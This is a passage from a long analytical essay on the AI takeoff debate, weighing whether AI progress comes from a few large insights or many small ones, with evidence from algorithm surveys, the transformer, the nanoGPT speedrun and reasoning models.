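All this evidence comes from other technologies and other research, and intelligence may be different. Hanson considers the objection that researchers may have found only small improvements because they have not yet reached the "mother lode". He observes that this amounts to believing intelligence is simple, with, say, ten large parts rather than 100,000 mostly small ones.

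He suspects that people pick up the belief in simplicity from academic life, where they admire short theories and brilliant individuals. They assume that the mathematician John von Neumann had five things that were better than other people's, not 100,000. This may explain why someone would believe in simplicity, but it doesn't show that the belief is false.

His more direct evidence is the brain, which he thinks is clever because it contains many powerful but specialised modules and uses several for each task. A commenter in *Steelmaning AI risk critiques* accepts that the modules exist but rejects his conclusion, arguing that an adult brain's modules develop through one very general learning system. If so, the number of modules is a poor guide to the number of discoveries AI needs, because someone who found the learning system would get the modules by running it. The question is then whether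 a good learning system is itself one idea or a thousand adjustments, which the anatomy of the adult brain doesn't settle.

### Large systems and large discoveries

Hanson's *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019) distinguishes the lumpiness of innovation from the lumpiness of tasks. Tasks are lumpy if one system can do a great many of them together much more efficiently than separate systems could. The paper discusses a book-length report by the engineer Eric Drexler, who expects advanced AI to consist of many services, often from separate companies, each with a narrow job such as translating, planning or testing other software. Even learning how to do a task would be a separate service from doing it.

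Showing that AI will be one big system does not show that a big insight will create it, because many small discoveries could also produce a single system that does everything. A big insight also doesn't have to lead to one big system, since a large discovery about learning could quickly improve many narrow services.

Drexler's critics mostly argue that tasks don't divide well into separate parts. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, points out that in vision and language, a network trained on the whole job has tended to beat a system built from hand-designed parts. He expects services to come first and a unified system to outperform them at most tasks later. Another critic argues that many services would need the same understanding of the world, so it would be more efficient to build it once.

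Hanson compares this to the old prediction that each industry would end up with one giant firm. Firms grow where work needs close coordination or is hard to write a contract for. Otherwise, buying from outsiders is usually cheaper, and most scholars no longer expect unregulated firms to become huge. On tasks, the critics have done better than Hanson since 2019, as a single language model now translates, writes programs and answers questions, though this doesn't show how many discoveries went into the model.

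### Crowded fields

Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build slightly worse AI first, and it will already be transforming the world when the better version arrives.

Christiano also argues that large insights become less likely as more people and money enter a field. A few people working on a problem can miss an important improvement for years, but thousands with large budgets soon find the improvements that are both valuable and easy, and progress then comes from harder or less valuable ones. He explains AlphaGo this way, because computer Go had been a field for individual programmers before a large laboratory entered it. Even so, he thinks the jump was worth only a few years of earlier progress. He expects the AI industry to have spent trillions of dollars on research by the time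 AI can transform the economy, so no newcomer will find the field as neglected as Go was.

One objection is that many researchers could spend heavily on improving today's methods while a faster one remains undiscovered. By the nineteenth century, breeders had worked for centuries to produce faster horses, but an investor who projected their progress forward would not have foreseen the motor car.

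Christiano agrees that such replacements happen all the time. But the new method usually starts out worse than the old one, as early cars did, and takes work to catch up. The best available transport therefore improves slowly until the new method matches the old one, then quickly, with no jump in between, as in Bostrom's two-part program. People can also see the new method catching up. His opponents reply that a method attracts little money while it is inferior, so many easy improvements remain when everyone switches to it. Christiano thinks this is true in small fields, but he says that in important ones investors usually arrive well before the new method overtakes the old.

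The argument also depends on how the field is defined. When the Wright brothers built their aeroplane, few people were working on heavier-than-air flight, but quite a few were working on flight in general, including balloons and airships. After almost any surprise, one can define the field so narrowly around the winning idea that hardly anybody was working on it. A theory that allows this would be hard to refute.

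The remedy is to define the field beforehand by its goal. Christiano's claim then becomes that neglected methods rarely jump suddenly and far ahead of the best existing ones at anything people care about a great deal, even something as broad as making money. We can check this claim, and he believes such jumps account for a small share of progress. But broad fields look smoother partly because jumps in their many branches average out, and the average can hide a jump in the branch that matters. The atomic bomb, for example, may have been a modest part of military technology as a whole in 1945, but it changed how destructive a war could be.

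Yudkowsky disputes an earlier step, the assumption that weaker AI will earn enough to attract trillions in investment. He thinks regulation and bureaucracy, rather than a shortage of cleverness, hold back most of the economy. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day gains little if permission to sell it takes years. AI might then have small economic effects until it is powerful enough to get around these obstacles, and the field would never become as crowded as Christiano expects. This dispute is more about institutions than algorithms, and spending on AI is easy to observe. Christiano himself has put the chance of a fast takeoff, as he measures it by world output, at about 30%.

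### Bottlenecks

An insight may also be large within its own area but make little difference overall. *Why AI may not foom* gives the example of a programmer, who must choose a feature, recall how the existing code works, compare ways to add the feature, write it, test it and debug it. If looking through old code takes 5% of the programmer's time, a tool that cuts this to nothing makes the programmer 1/0.95 times as fast, a gain of about 5%.

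If intelligence likewise consists of many different processes, each using a small share of the computation, then no single improvement can speed up the whole by much. By Amdahl's law, an insight has to speed up at least 90% of the work to make the whole ten times as fast, and at least 99.9% to make it a thousand times as fast.

A mathematician could object that an algorithm is sometimes the entire problem. Someone who wants to factor a large number needs only a factoring method. The usual answer is that factoring is a small part of some larger job, which is part of a still larger one. This is often true, but people can use it to dismiss any discovery. Anyone who can factor large numbers quickly can break some widely used codes, even if factoring is a small part of a larger project.

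Equally clever insights also speed up work more when fewer bottlenecks remain. If a job has twenty subtasks that each take 5% of the time, and insights remove them one by one, the first insight makes the work about 5% faster. After eighteen, the work is ten times as fast, and the nineteenth doubles that to twenty times. The bottleneck argument is therefore good evidence that an isolated insight will have a disappointingly small effect today, but weaker evidence about the last few steps before full automation.

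An insight avoids the bottleneck if it improves nearly every subtask at once, as a much better general method of learning might. Forethought, a research group, discusses the concern that today's algorithms would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect, though it doubts that such bottlenecks would stop AI progress from accelerating. A method that learned a job from a few examples would ease this bottleneck across the economy. A practical algorithm for NP-complete problems would apply even more widely.

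### What would change their minds

Hanson has been the most specific about what could change his view of intelligence. He told AI Impacts that examples of single innovations that greatly improved a whole system could do so, and that evidence of important architectural differences between human and other primate brains would particularly influence him. After AlphaGo Zero, he said that two such leaps in a row would count for much more than one. He also proposed checking whether citations are more unequally distributed in machine learning than in other fields. That test is easy to run, but if citations depend on a paper's rank among other papers rather than the size of its contribution, finding the usual inequality would prove little.

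Christiano said that his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if the world had spent $100 billion on AI research in all of history and then spent $1 trillion in a single year, since a sudden increase in spending can produce an AlphaGo-sized jump in any field. He also expects AI to double the overall pace of AI research at some point, then to double it again in less time. He said he would have been wrong if human gatekeepers always kept the whole process from speeding up.

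In 2013 Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down its assumed returns on investment in intelligence, so that they could rule some of them out by checking them against history. Eight years later, he and Christiano disagreed about what progress from 2015 to 2020 showed. Yudkowsky thought it had been even less like Hanson's picture than he had expected, and counted this as his own error. Christiano thought it was evidence against Yudkowsky's view. Yudkowsky offered few near-term predictions, because his confident claims are about AI at a later stage. But when Christiano described an AI industry with trillions of dollars in investment and revenue before any takeoff, Yudkowsky said it sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. He hoped they could find something earlier to bet on.

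## Has algorithmic progress come in large steps or small ones?

Most recorded improvements to algorithms have been small, but a few large ones often supply much of the total gain, with their share depending on what one measures. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) traces about 72% of the progress it can account for in language models between 2012 and 2023 to a single design change. The same change brings a much smaller advantage in models trained with little computing power.

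Improvements to an algorithm multiply, so researchers usually compare them on a logarithmic scale. If two successive changes each make a program ten times as fast, each accounts for half of the 100-fold gain on that scale, even though the first saves more time. Researchers can also run an old method and a new one on the same computer, which gives better evidence of the size of an advance than the citation counts Hanson relied on.

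### Surveys of classical algorithms

The first broad survey, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), grew out of the takeoff debate. It collected records for chess and Go programs, physics simulations, factoring large numbers, machine learning, SAT solvers (which look for a way to make a logical formula true) and mixed integer programming (finding the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers). Gains from better algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from better hardware. The algorithmic gains were mostly incremental, and progress looked fairly smooth over periods of years.

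Grace warned that these figures were probably optimistic. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) reports her reasons: people notice problems where progress is fast, problems with good measures tend to progress faster, and authors may have motives of their own. Mixed integer programming is an example of the first. According to AI Impacts, it attracted attention because its performance had already improved so much. Other optimisation problems had a patchier record. The survey also stops in 2013, just as neural networks were starting to improve quickly.

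In *Why does hardware grow like algorithms*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson finds one explanation roughly plausible for why algorithms improve at about the same pace as hardware. There may always be plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms, but most are hard to explore on the computers of the day. Faster computers let researchers try more of them, and some beat the existing method. If so, algorithms that run on many processors at once should keep improving as before, while those that need one fast processor should improve more slowly, because single processors no longer get faster at the old rate.

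A larger study, Sherry and Thompson's *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021), found much more variation. It grouped algorithms into families, each containing the known methods for one problem. *Measuring the Pace of Innovation* gives the example of sorting, a family of 25 algorithms that includes bubble sort and merge sort. The study covered 113 families, using data from 57 textbooks and more than 1,110 research papers, according to VentureBeat's *Improved algorithms may be more important for AI performance than faster hardware*.

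About half of the algorithm families had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved enough to transform how and where people could use them. For problems of moderate size, 30% to 43% of families had gained at least as much from better algorithms as from better hardware.

One of the largest improvements is in the maximum subarray problem, which involves finding the unbroken stretch of a list of positive and negative numbers that has the largest sum. The obvious method adds up every possible stretch and needs about *n*³ steps for *n* numbers. A better method needs only about *n* steps. It reads the list once, keeping a running total that it resets to zero whenever the total falls below zero, and records the highest total so far. The Computing Community Consortium (2024) reports that the gain is a trillion-fold for a million numbers, while hardware improved about 30,000-fold over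 the same 30 years. The gain grows with the length of the list, and for a hundred numbers it is only 10,000-fold.

The discovery also doesn't help with sorting a list or planning a route. By Yudkowsky's definition, it makes the few problems it governs much easier to solve. Sherry and Thompson's results suggest that this is typical, since an insight that transformed one family usually left many others unchanged.

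The study has two important limits as evidence about AI. It covers only exact algorithms, which guarantee the right answer, so it leaves out neural networks and the rules of thumb that engineers use for the hardest problems. It also compares algorithms only by how the number of operations grows with the size of the problem. This method is biased towards large steps because it misses the many small improvements that make a program run two or three times as fast without changing the growth rate.

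### Factoring and compilers

The best-known example of an algorithm outperforming a forecast comes from factoring. In 1977 *Scientific American* published a 129-digit number, now called RSA-129, and offered $100 to anyone who could find its two prime factors. Ronald Rivest, who co-invented the code that relies on such numbers, estimated that factoring a number of about that size would take 40 quadrillion years. In 1994 about 600 volunteers finished factoring RSA-129 after eight months, using about 1,600 computers.

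This looks like evidence of an enormous insight, but most of the gap came from the estimate. In their 1978 paper on the code, Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman gave a formula for the fastest method they knew, which needs about

e^√(ln *n* × ln ln *n*)

operations to factor a number *n*. For RSA-129 that is roughly 6 × 10¹⁷ operations, or 20,000 years on a computer that performs a million a second. The first estimate was therefore about two trillion times too high by the inventors' own formula. The volunteers used the equivalent of about 5,000 years on a computer that executes a million instructions a second. An operation in the formula may take several instructions, so the comparison is rough, but it leaves no room for a trillion-fold improvement in method between 1978 and 1994.

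The volunteers did rely on a real advance, the quadratic sieve, which Carl Pomerance devised in 1981 and which made large factorisations practical. They reached the scale they needed by sharing the work over the internet. Even so, a forecaster's surprise is a poor measure of an insight's size, because the forecast may have been wrong.

Compilers are at the opposite extreme. In the late 1990s the computer scientist Todd Proebsting suggested running a typical program with and without the compiler's optimisations, and estimated that they made it about four times faster. If that was the result of 36 years of research, compilers had doubled the speed of programs every 18 years, or about 4% a year. Proebsting offered this as a provocation, and it leaves out compilers' effect on programmers' productivity. But it shows how thousands of clever ideas can add up to a modest gain when each applies only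 to a small part of a program.

### Jumps in other technologies

By 2020 AI Impacts had extended its search for historical jumps to 37 technological trends. It found ten events that each brought more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. They include the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the atomic bomb, and a superconductor that worked at much higher temperatures than its predecessors, but no algorithms.

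Jumps must be rarer across all technologies than ten events from 37 trends would imply, because the researchers were looking for jumps and invited the public to suggest some. It is also hard to say how many of the ten count as insights. One was the *Great Eastern*, a ship several times the size of any before it. Its builder, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, understood that larger ships use fuel more efficiently, but the jump in size came mainly from a decision to spend a great deal of money on one ship.

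### What made language models more efficient?

For AI, the early estimates of gains in algorithmic efficiency were large. Gundlach and colleagues cite Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown's finding that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated from the published results of hundreds of models that language models had become about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, doubling every eight months. Parker Whitfill has since argued that the true figure may be about a tenth of theirs, because newer methods also tended to run on larger computers, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the methods from that of the added computation.

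Neither method shows which discoveries produced the gain. Gundlach and colleagues therefore ran experiments, published in November 2025 and since revised. They took a small modern language model, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the newer components had reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two.

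The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the change of design discussed below, gives a 21.7-fold gain, but all the changes together produced only a 7.9-fold gain. Including published estimates for three changes not tested in these experiments (using only part of the network for each word, better training data, and better methods of splitting text into units) raises the total to about 76-fold. That is still roughly 290 times smaller than 22,000.

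Most of the missing progress seems to come from the transformer, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that nearly all large language models now use. The best earlier language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which process a text one word at a time and carry forward a compressed summary of the earlier words. A transformer can use any earlier word directly, and during training it can process all the words of a passage at once.

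Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformers to reach a low level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer's advantage was about 77-fold at the amounts of computation developers used in 2017. Extending the same curves to 2023, they estimate a 352-fold advantage for early transformers over LSTMs.

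Another 3.7-fold gain comes from dividing computation better between model size and training data. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI advised using most of any extra computation for larger models. Two years later a DeepMind team found that model size and data should grow equally, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained with it. The remaining innovations contribute 2.6-fold. The three gains multiply to about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer accounts for 72% of this total, and the transformer and Chinchilla scaling together account for 88%. Ho and colleagues' estimate is 6.5 times larger. Better data, many smaller innovations or errors in the extrapolation could account for the difference.

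The extrapolation is the weakest part of the study. The models had at most 29 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The researchers fitted their curves to small training runs, starting at about 10¹⁶ operations, and extended them to 1.3 × 10²², their figure for the computation used to train a notable model in 2023. Extending a curve that far turns a small error in its slope into a large error in the estimate. However, when the researchers changed the difference between the slopes by 25% in either direction, the two large changes still supplied most of the gain. Far more people have also tuned transformers than LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap.

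### Why the transformer's advantage grows

A language model makes some errors that no method could avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. As computation increases, the avoidable error tends to fall along a power law. Suppose the old method leaves an avoidable error of *A*/*C*^*a* after using an amount of computation *C*, and the new method leaves *B*/*D*^*b* after using *D*. When the two errors are equal,

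*C*/*D* = constant × *C*^(1 − *a*/*b*).

The left side is the gain in efficiency. If *a* and *b* are equal, the gain is constant, and the new method might, for example, need half as much computation at every scale. If *b* is larger, the gain grows with the amount of computation. Gundlach and colleagues found nearly identical slopes for old and modern transformers, but a steeper slope for transformers than for LSTMs.

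By one estimate, the transformer's measured advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year when computing budgets grow 4.1-fold a year, or about 2.2-fold for every tenfold increase in computation. The discovery was made in 2017, but its value kept growing for years as developers bought more computers. Measured progress therefore also depends on the baseline. In one example, the advantage of a modern transformer that uses only part of its network for each word grows every year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at twofold when measured against an ordinary transformer.

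In this respect the transformer resembles the method from the first section that needs 1,000 × *n* steps instead of *n*². If someone had first discovered the transformer in 2023, with that year's computers already available, they would have gained the full advantage at once.

Such an insight may also be hard to recognise early. If a method helps only at large scale, a researcher with little computing power may test it, see no improvement and drop it. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some methods could even make small models worse and large models better.

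*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) applies these findings to automated AI research. Economists usually assume that AI capability is the product of algorithm quality and the computation used for training, so doubling either one doubles capability. In the paper's extreme alternative, better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough computation to make use of them, as would happen if capability equaled whichever of the two was smaller. If automated researchers then made algorithms a thousand times better in a month, capability would rise only to the limit set by computation and stay there until someone built more computers. Real algorithms probably lie between these two cases, but the more they depend on scale, the less a burst of insights can achieve without more computation.

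### The speedrun: more than eighty small races

The most detailed public record of progress comes from the *nanoGPT speedrun*, a contest to train a small language model of about 124 million parameters to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The data and hardware stay the same, so nearly all of the improvement comes from methods and programming. The first time listed on the contest's page, *Modded-NanoGPT*, is 45 minutes, from May 2024. In June 2026, a post collected by Backlist, a link-sharing site, reported that AI had helped set a record of 77.34 seconds, which is about 35 times faster.

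The five largest steps all came in the first six months.

| Record | Main changes | Time in minutes | Speed-up | Share of logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Four changes, including a new activation function | 22.3 to 15.2 | 1.47 times | 10.8% |
| 2 | Learning rate and a new way to encode word positions | 45 to 31.4 | 1.43 times | 10.1% |
| 12 | A faster attention library and much longer passages | 7.2 to 5.03 | 1.43 times | 10.1% |
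| 9 | Three changes, including extra connections between layers | 10.8 to 8.2 | 1.32 times | 7.8% |
| 3 | The Muon optimizer | 31.4 to 24.9 | 1.26 times | 6.5% |

Together these five steps made training five times as fast, which is about 45% of the total logarithmic gain. If all of the more than eighty records had contributed equally, five would have supplied about 6%. Progress was quite uneven, although no single step halved the time. A later record is very unlikely to have displaced any of these five. When ClassicLarry cut the time from 104.9 to 99.3 seconds (*New Record*, 2026), another participant remarked that a 5% improvement was big by then.

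The largest steps were not necessarily the most original. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, classified the 77 records up to March 2026 by how original each idea was. Shallow and moderate ideas gave a speed-up of about 21-fold, and deep ideas and breakthroughs multiplied that by only about 1.5, for a total of 31-fold at the time. Record 12, for example, consisted largely of switching to a newly released software library. METR counts Muon, a better rule for adjusting a model's parameters during training, as a breakthrough because developers later used it in much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, but it was only the fifth-largest step in the speedrun.

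METR made the classification with the help of an AI model, and it involves considerable judgement. It also measures originality within the contest, although a library that takes an afternoon to install may contain years of other people's insights. By METR's count, ideas imported directly from elsewhere gave a 6.7-fold speed-up, adapted ideas 3.0-fold, and ideas invented in the speedrun 1.6-fold. The first twenty records mostly applied published research, and Muon was the only invention among them. About a third of the later records were inventions, but by then the gains were much smaller. Four of the 77 records are credited to an AI agent along with a person, and METR rates all four as shallow or moderate.

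*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists sixteen later improvements, each worth between half a second and four seconds. The steps were small partly because competitors had already tuned all the parts of the program to work together. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) describes how three students tried dozens of ideas to take about 0.6 seconds off a record of 81.8 seconds. A new component had to beat one that experts had tuned for months, whereas the change that worked added a correction to the existing program with about 15 lines of code, so it only had to improve on the program without it.

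Some of the ideas may have failed because the contest doesn't suit them. The students tried several new optimizers, including one that averages information over tens of thousands of training steps, but a record run now lasts only about 1,450 steps. An optimizer like that can't prove useful in so short a run, but it might still help a large model. ClassicLarry is similarly cautious about his own failed attempts to extend his idea, because he thinks negative results mean very little when success depends so much on execution.

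The speedrun is also weak evidence about very large insights, because it began with a transformer and keeps the model small. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, by one of the researchers behind *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, finds no clear case in the speedrun of a method whose advantage grows strongly with scale. Some of the gains do carry over to larger models. The organisers report on the contest's page that their October 2024 methods trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model 2.5 times as cheaply as the baseline. By then the small model trained about 3.5 times as fast as its own baseline.

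Estimates of the yearly rate depend heavily on the start date. A 31-fold gain in the 22 months to March 2026 is about 6.5-fold a year. But the 2024 baseline closely followed the 2019 model GPT-2 and left out much of what researchers had discovered since. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* therefore spreads the gain over the seven years from 2019 to 2026 and gets about 1.6-fold a year. This agrees with the 1.58-fold a year that the earlier experiments imply for models of about this size. The agreement is partly luck, because for 2019 to 2023, the only period both estimates cover, the experiments imply a total gain of 2.85-fold and the speedrun rate implies 6.77-fold.

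The post estimates that including better training text and better use of it would multiply the gain by roughly another ten, for a total of about 300-fold in seven years, or 2.2-fold a year. Price is a still broader measure, since it reflects cheaper computing as well as better methods. Andrej Karpathy, whose program was the speedrun's starting point, calculated in January 2026 that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-2 had fallen from about $43,000 to $73 in seven years (reproduced in Willison 2026). That is a fall of about 600-fold, or 2.5-fold a year. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* puts the fall in hardware prices alone at roughly tenfold between 2019 and 2024.

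### Reasoning models

Reasoning models are the strongest candidate for a large insight since the transformer. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a language model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and the same method helped with mathematics, science and programming. Other companies released their own reasoning models within months, so OpenAI's lead was short.

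The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 or 167 in September 2026, depending on the edition of the index. The two largest increases in the record score over this period came with o1-preview (5.9 points) and o1 (another 6.1 points). Together they account for about 29% of the rise to 167 (12.0 of 41.2 points).

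The 12-point jump equals about four years of progress at the rate before o1-preview, when the record had risen only about 4.5 points in eighteen months. Since o1, the record has risen about 14 points a year, so a gain of that size takes about ten months. The two releases could be a jump along a steady trend or the start of a faster one. The later figures fit a faster trend better, since the old rate did not resume.

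The index measures what a model can do, whatever made it capable, so it doesn't separate the new method's contribution to the rise from those of computation and data. Reasoning models use much more computation to answer a question than earlier models did. They also had new training data and built on language models that were improving anyway. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Arden Berg that reasoning improved models about as much as using ten times the computation in the main phase of training would have, at a substantially higher cost per answer. The idea was also not entirely new, since researchers had been prompting language models to reason step by step since 2022.

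Whether a release counts as a record step depends on which tests the index includes. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-6 Astra set a new record in mathematics, with 170, but scored 164 in software engineering, below the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

### What counts as one step

Estimates of the share of progress that comes from large steps can differ greatly even when they are based on the same facts, and there are three different estimates for the small speedrun.

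| Record of progress | How gains are counted | Largest contributions | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, 2012–2023 | Logarithm of computation saved, at 2023 scale | Transformer | 72% |
| Small speedrun, 2024–2026 | Logarithm of training time | Five largest records | 45% |
| Small speedrun, 2024–2026 | The same, with combined changes separated | Five largest changes | 31% |
| Small speedrun, 2024–2026 | Minutes saved | Five largest records | 74% |
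| Medium speedrun, 2024–2025 | Logarithm of training time | First record after the baseline | 93% |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, 2023–2026 | Index points | o1-preview and o1 | 29% |

Counting minutes makes the early records look much larger, because there were more minutes to save. Three of the top five records combined two, three and four changes respectively, and the 31% comes from dividing each record's gain evenly among its changes. An even split is arbitrary, but measuring individual ideas requires some split. The transformer also combined several existing ideas, including attention, which translation programs had used since 2014. Counting each of those ideas separately would make the history of language models look less lumpy too.

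The contest's second track, for a model of 350 million parameters, shows that the apparent size of a step depends on how often records are posted. It also began with a baseline from May 2024, which took 5.8 hours. Nobody posted a record until January 2025, when the organiser cut the time to 29.3 minutes by applying everything competitors had learned on the small model. Most of this twelvefold speedup, which appears as a single record, came from the same small improvements that fill nineteen entries on the other track. Six more records brought the time to 24.5 minutes by April.

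The best measure depends on the question. For how much warning people would get, the most useful measure is what AI systems could do from month to month, where growing computing power has smoothed out the effect of the transformer. For whether one project could pull far ahead of its rivals, it is how much more efficiently a single secret idea would let that project use the computers it already has. By Gundlach and colleagues' estimates, the transformer would have given a project that kept it secret about a 77-fold gain in computing efficiency in 2017, and a 352-fold gain in 2023 if everybody else had still been using LSTMs.

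## Is today's AI missing an insight?

People who expect AI to surpass humans at nearly everything disagree about how many more discoveries as large as the transformer this will take. In a 2023 TED talk, Yudkowsky guessed between zero and two. Reasoning models arrived the following year, and if they count as one such discovery, his guess leaves at most one more. Others have since argued for answers from zero to several, and some doubt that anyone can know the number.

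### One missing insight or none

Eli Tyre, who writes about AI risk, thinks the most important question is whether AI is missing any insights at all. If it isn't, developers already have the methods they need: they train transformers on text from the internet, then use reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and add training material produced by stronger models. Each model would be somewhat better than the last at working on its own, progressing from the level of an intern to that of a senior programmer and eventually an exceptional researcher. Tyre thinks this could take only weeks inside one company, but without a sudden jump.

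If an insight is missing, today's models could become superhuman in many fields without ever managing open-ended science. Tyre's example of a missing insight is a way for a model to keep revising its concepts as it works. Whoever finds the insight would also benefit from everything developers had already built, as in Bostrom's argument about a late insight. The first complete system would know far more than any person, hold more in mind at once and think much faster. Tyre thinks it might already be the most capable being on Earth, even if it were as primitive compared with its successors as GPT-2 was. The world could then go from useful tools to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within hours or days. Governments would also find this harder to prevent, because one researcher's idea is harder to monitor than huge data centres.

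The size of the jump depends on how well the missing insight works at first. Suppose a model thinks fifty times as fast as a scientist but can't solve a certain class of problems at all. If a crude version of the new method lets it solve 1% of the problems the scientist could, it does half as much useful work as the scientist (50 × 0.01). At 20%, it does as much as ten scientists. If developers needed a year to get from 1% to 20%, people would have some warning, even though the model had its speed and knowledge from the start.

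One person who replied to Tyre expects this kind of gradual improvement, noting that OpenAI had a prototype of its reasoning method by November 2023, ten months before it released o1-preview. They give about a 10% chance that a breakthrough lasting a month or so takes AI from well below "very powerful" to that level. They give about a 40% chance to a milder possibility, that very powerful AI arrives while a method less than a year old is making progress substantially faster.

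### Byrnes's simple core of intelligence

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, has made the most detailed recent case for a large missing insight. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and that language models don't have it. His evidence is the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he regards as more or less one learning algorithm running in 100 million similar units. Its design has to fit into a rather small genome, and, as Yudkowsky also argues, people use it for far more than evolution shaped it to do. There are dozens of theories of what the cortex's six or so layers do, but they contradict each other, and nobody has turned one into a program that does what the cortex does.

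The ability to learn new work without help matters most to Byrnes. Economists tend to assume that people will have to adapt AI to each new job, such as industrial design. Many AI researchers expect other AI systems to do the adapting. Byrnes expects that no adapting will be needed, because an AGI would learn the job as a person does. Someone who starts operating an unfamiliar robot gets much better at it within hours, using the brain they already have.

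Byrnes thinks language models get nearly all their power from imitating human text. Imitation gives them impressive skills quickly, but he doesn't see how it could take them far beyond what people already know. Children who grow up without a grammatical language create one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did, but a language model trained on text without grammar would not. This is a real difference, though a model that already has grammar doesn't need to invent it. Reasoning models also learn from whether their answers are correct, so imitation is not their only source of skill. Byrnes believes this kind of training won't be enough either, but says he won't argue for that in the post.

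He guesses that the new method could train a system to human level on one gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the computation that developers were using for language models in 2022. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10²². Ten of Nvidia's H100 chips, each running at a full speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, could do that in 23 days. This is close to the couple of weeks he expects training to take. He thinks tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford to do this training.

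Byrnes also expects the last stage of research to be short. Once the method does anything impressive, he thinks superintelligence will take another 0 to 30 person-years, compared with the millions in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress. He expects this to take between zero and two calendar years, even if AI does none of the research. He compares the new method to AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that also learned chess and shogi, which took a lot of work to bring to the level of a skilled human and very little more to take far beyond it. If developers got stuck, they could look for answers in 100,000 papers on the details of the brain, which would be much easier to use once someone understood the main idea.

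None of this means the discovery is close. He puts it at "probably 5 to 25 years" away.

### How fast would a new method pass human level?

Christiano's argument about crowded fields is a problem for Byrnes, because it implies that somebody should already have found such a valuable method. Byrnes accepts that sudden and very profitable breakthroughs are rare, but gives examples of simple ideas that people missed for a long time, such as wheels on suitcases. The Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, may still turn out to have a short proof, despite its long-standing million-dollar prize. The cortex is better evidence than either example, because it shows that a very different learning algorithm exists. But it doesn't show that a small team could find the algorithm and finish the work within two years.

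A comment under *Foom & Doom 1* accepts that a new method is possible but expects a slower takeoff. The first version would probably be inefficient, and developers would run it on their largest computers or combine it with language models. Someone would use a much larger cluster to automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. The commenter adds that a simple core can take years to turn into a good system. One could explain the core of modern language models in thirty pages, but getting them to their present level took many years of research.

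The commenter draws a different lesson from chess and Go, where programs took many years to pass through the range of human ability. Based on a version of AlphaGo Zero, the commenter estimates that going from a skilled player to one well beyond the best human takes roughly 30 to 300 times as much computation. That improvement is about 5.5 standard deviations of human skill, with each tenfold increase in computation adding two to four. In practice, the commenter expects a tenfold increase to add only about 1.2 standard deviations when AI is matching the best humans. At that rate, the whole improvement would take about 40,000 times as much computation (10^(5.5/1.2)).

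Whether such a climb slows takeoff depends on how much hardware the first human-level system needs. If it runs on one gaming card, a company can rent enough cards for 300 copies in an afternoon, but if it fills the world's largest data centre, there isn't enough hardware to run 300 copies. Byrnes thinks researchers will make the method efficient while it is still obscure, because nobody would run a training program for a year if a few months of engineering could shorten it. But few engineers work on an obscure method, so much of that work may remain when the method first shows promise.

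Byrnes and Tyre also imagine different kinds of insight. Tyre's missing piece could be added to a language model, and the combined system would inherit the model's knowledge and probably its need for large computers. Byrnes expects language models to be replaced by a system that begins knowing nothing and learns quickly. Better language models would therefore make Tyre's jump larger but have little effect on Byrnes's.

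### Can anyone count the missing insights?

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski, who both work on the theory of AI alignment, debated this in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025). Benson-Tilsen thinks general intelligence probably needs several algorithmic ideas, and he sees no strong evidence that researchers have most of them. In an earlier essay, *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he defines AGI as AI that can figure out how to figure things out, and can use the results to change the world as humanity has. He gives less than a 4% chance that the kind of work OpenAI does will lead to AGI by 2030. He reports that Demski's estimate for AGI by 2030 was 60%.

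Many researchers once assumed that a machine would need general intelligence to hold a fluent conversation. When language models managed it, these researchers concluded that the models were surprisingly intelligent. Benson-Tilsen thinks they should also have concluded that conversation requires less intelligence than they had thought.

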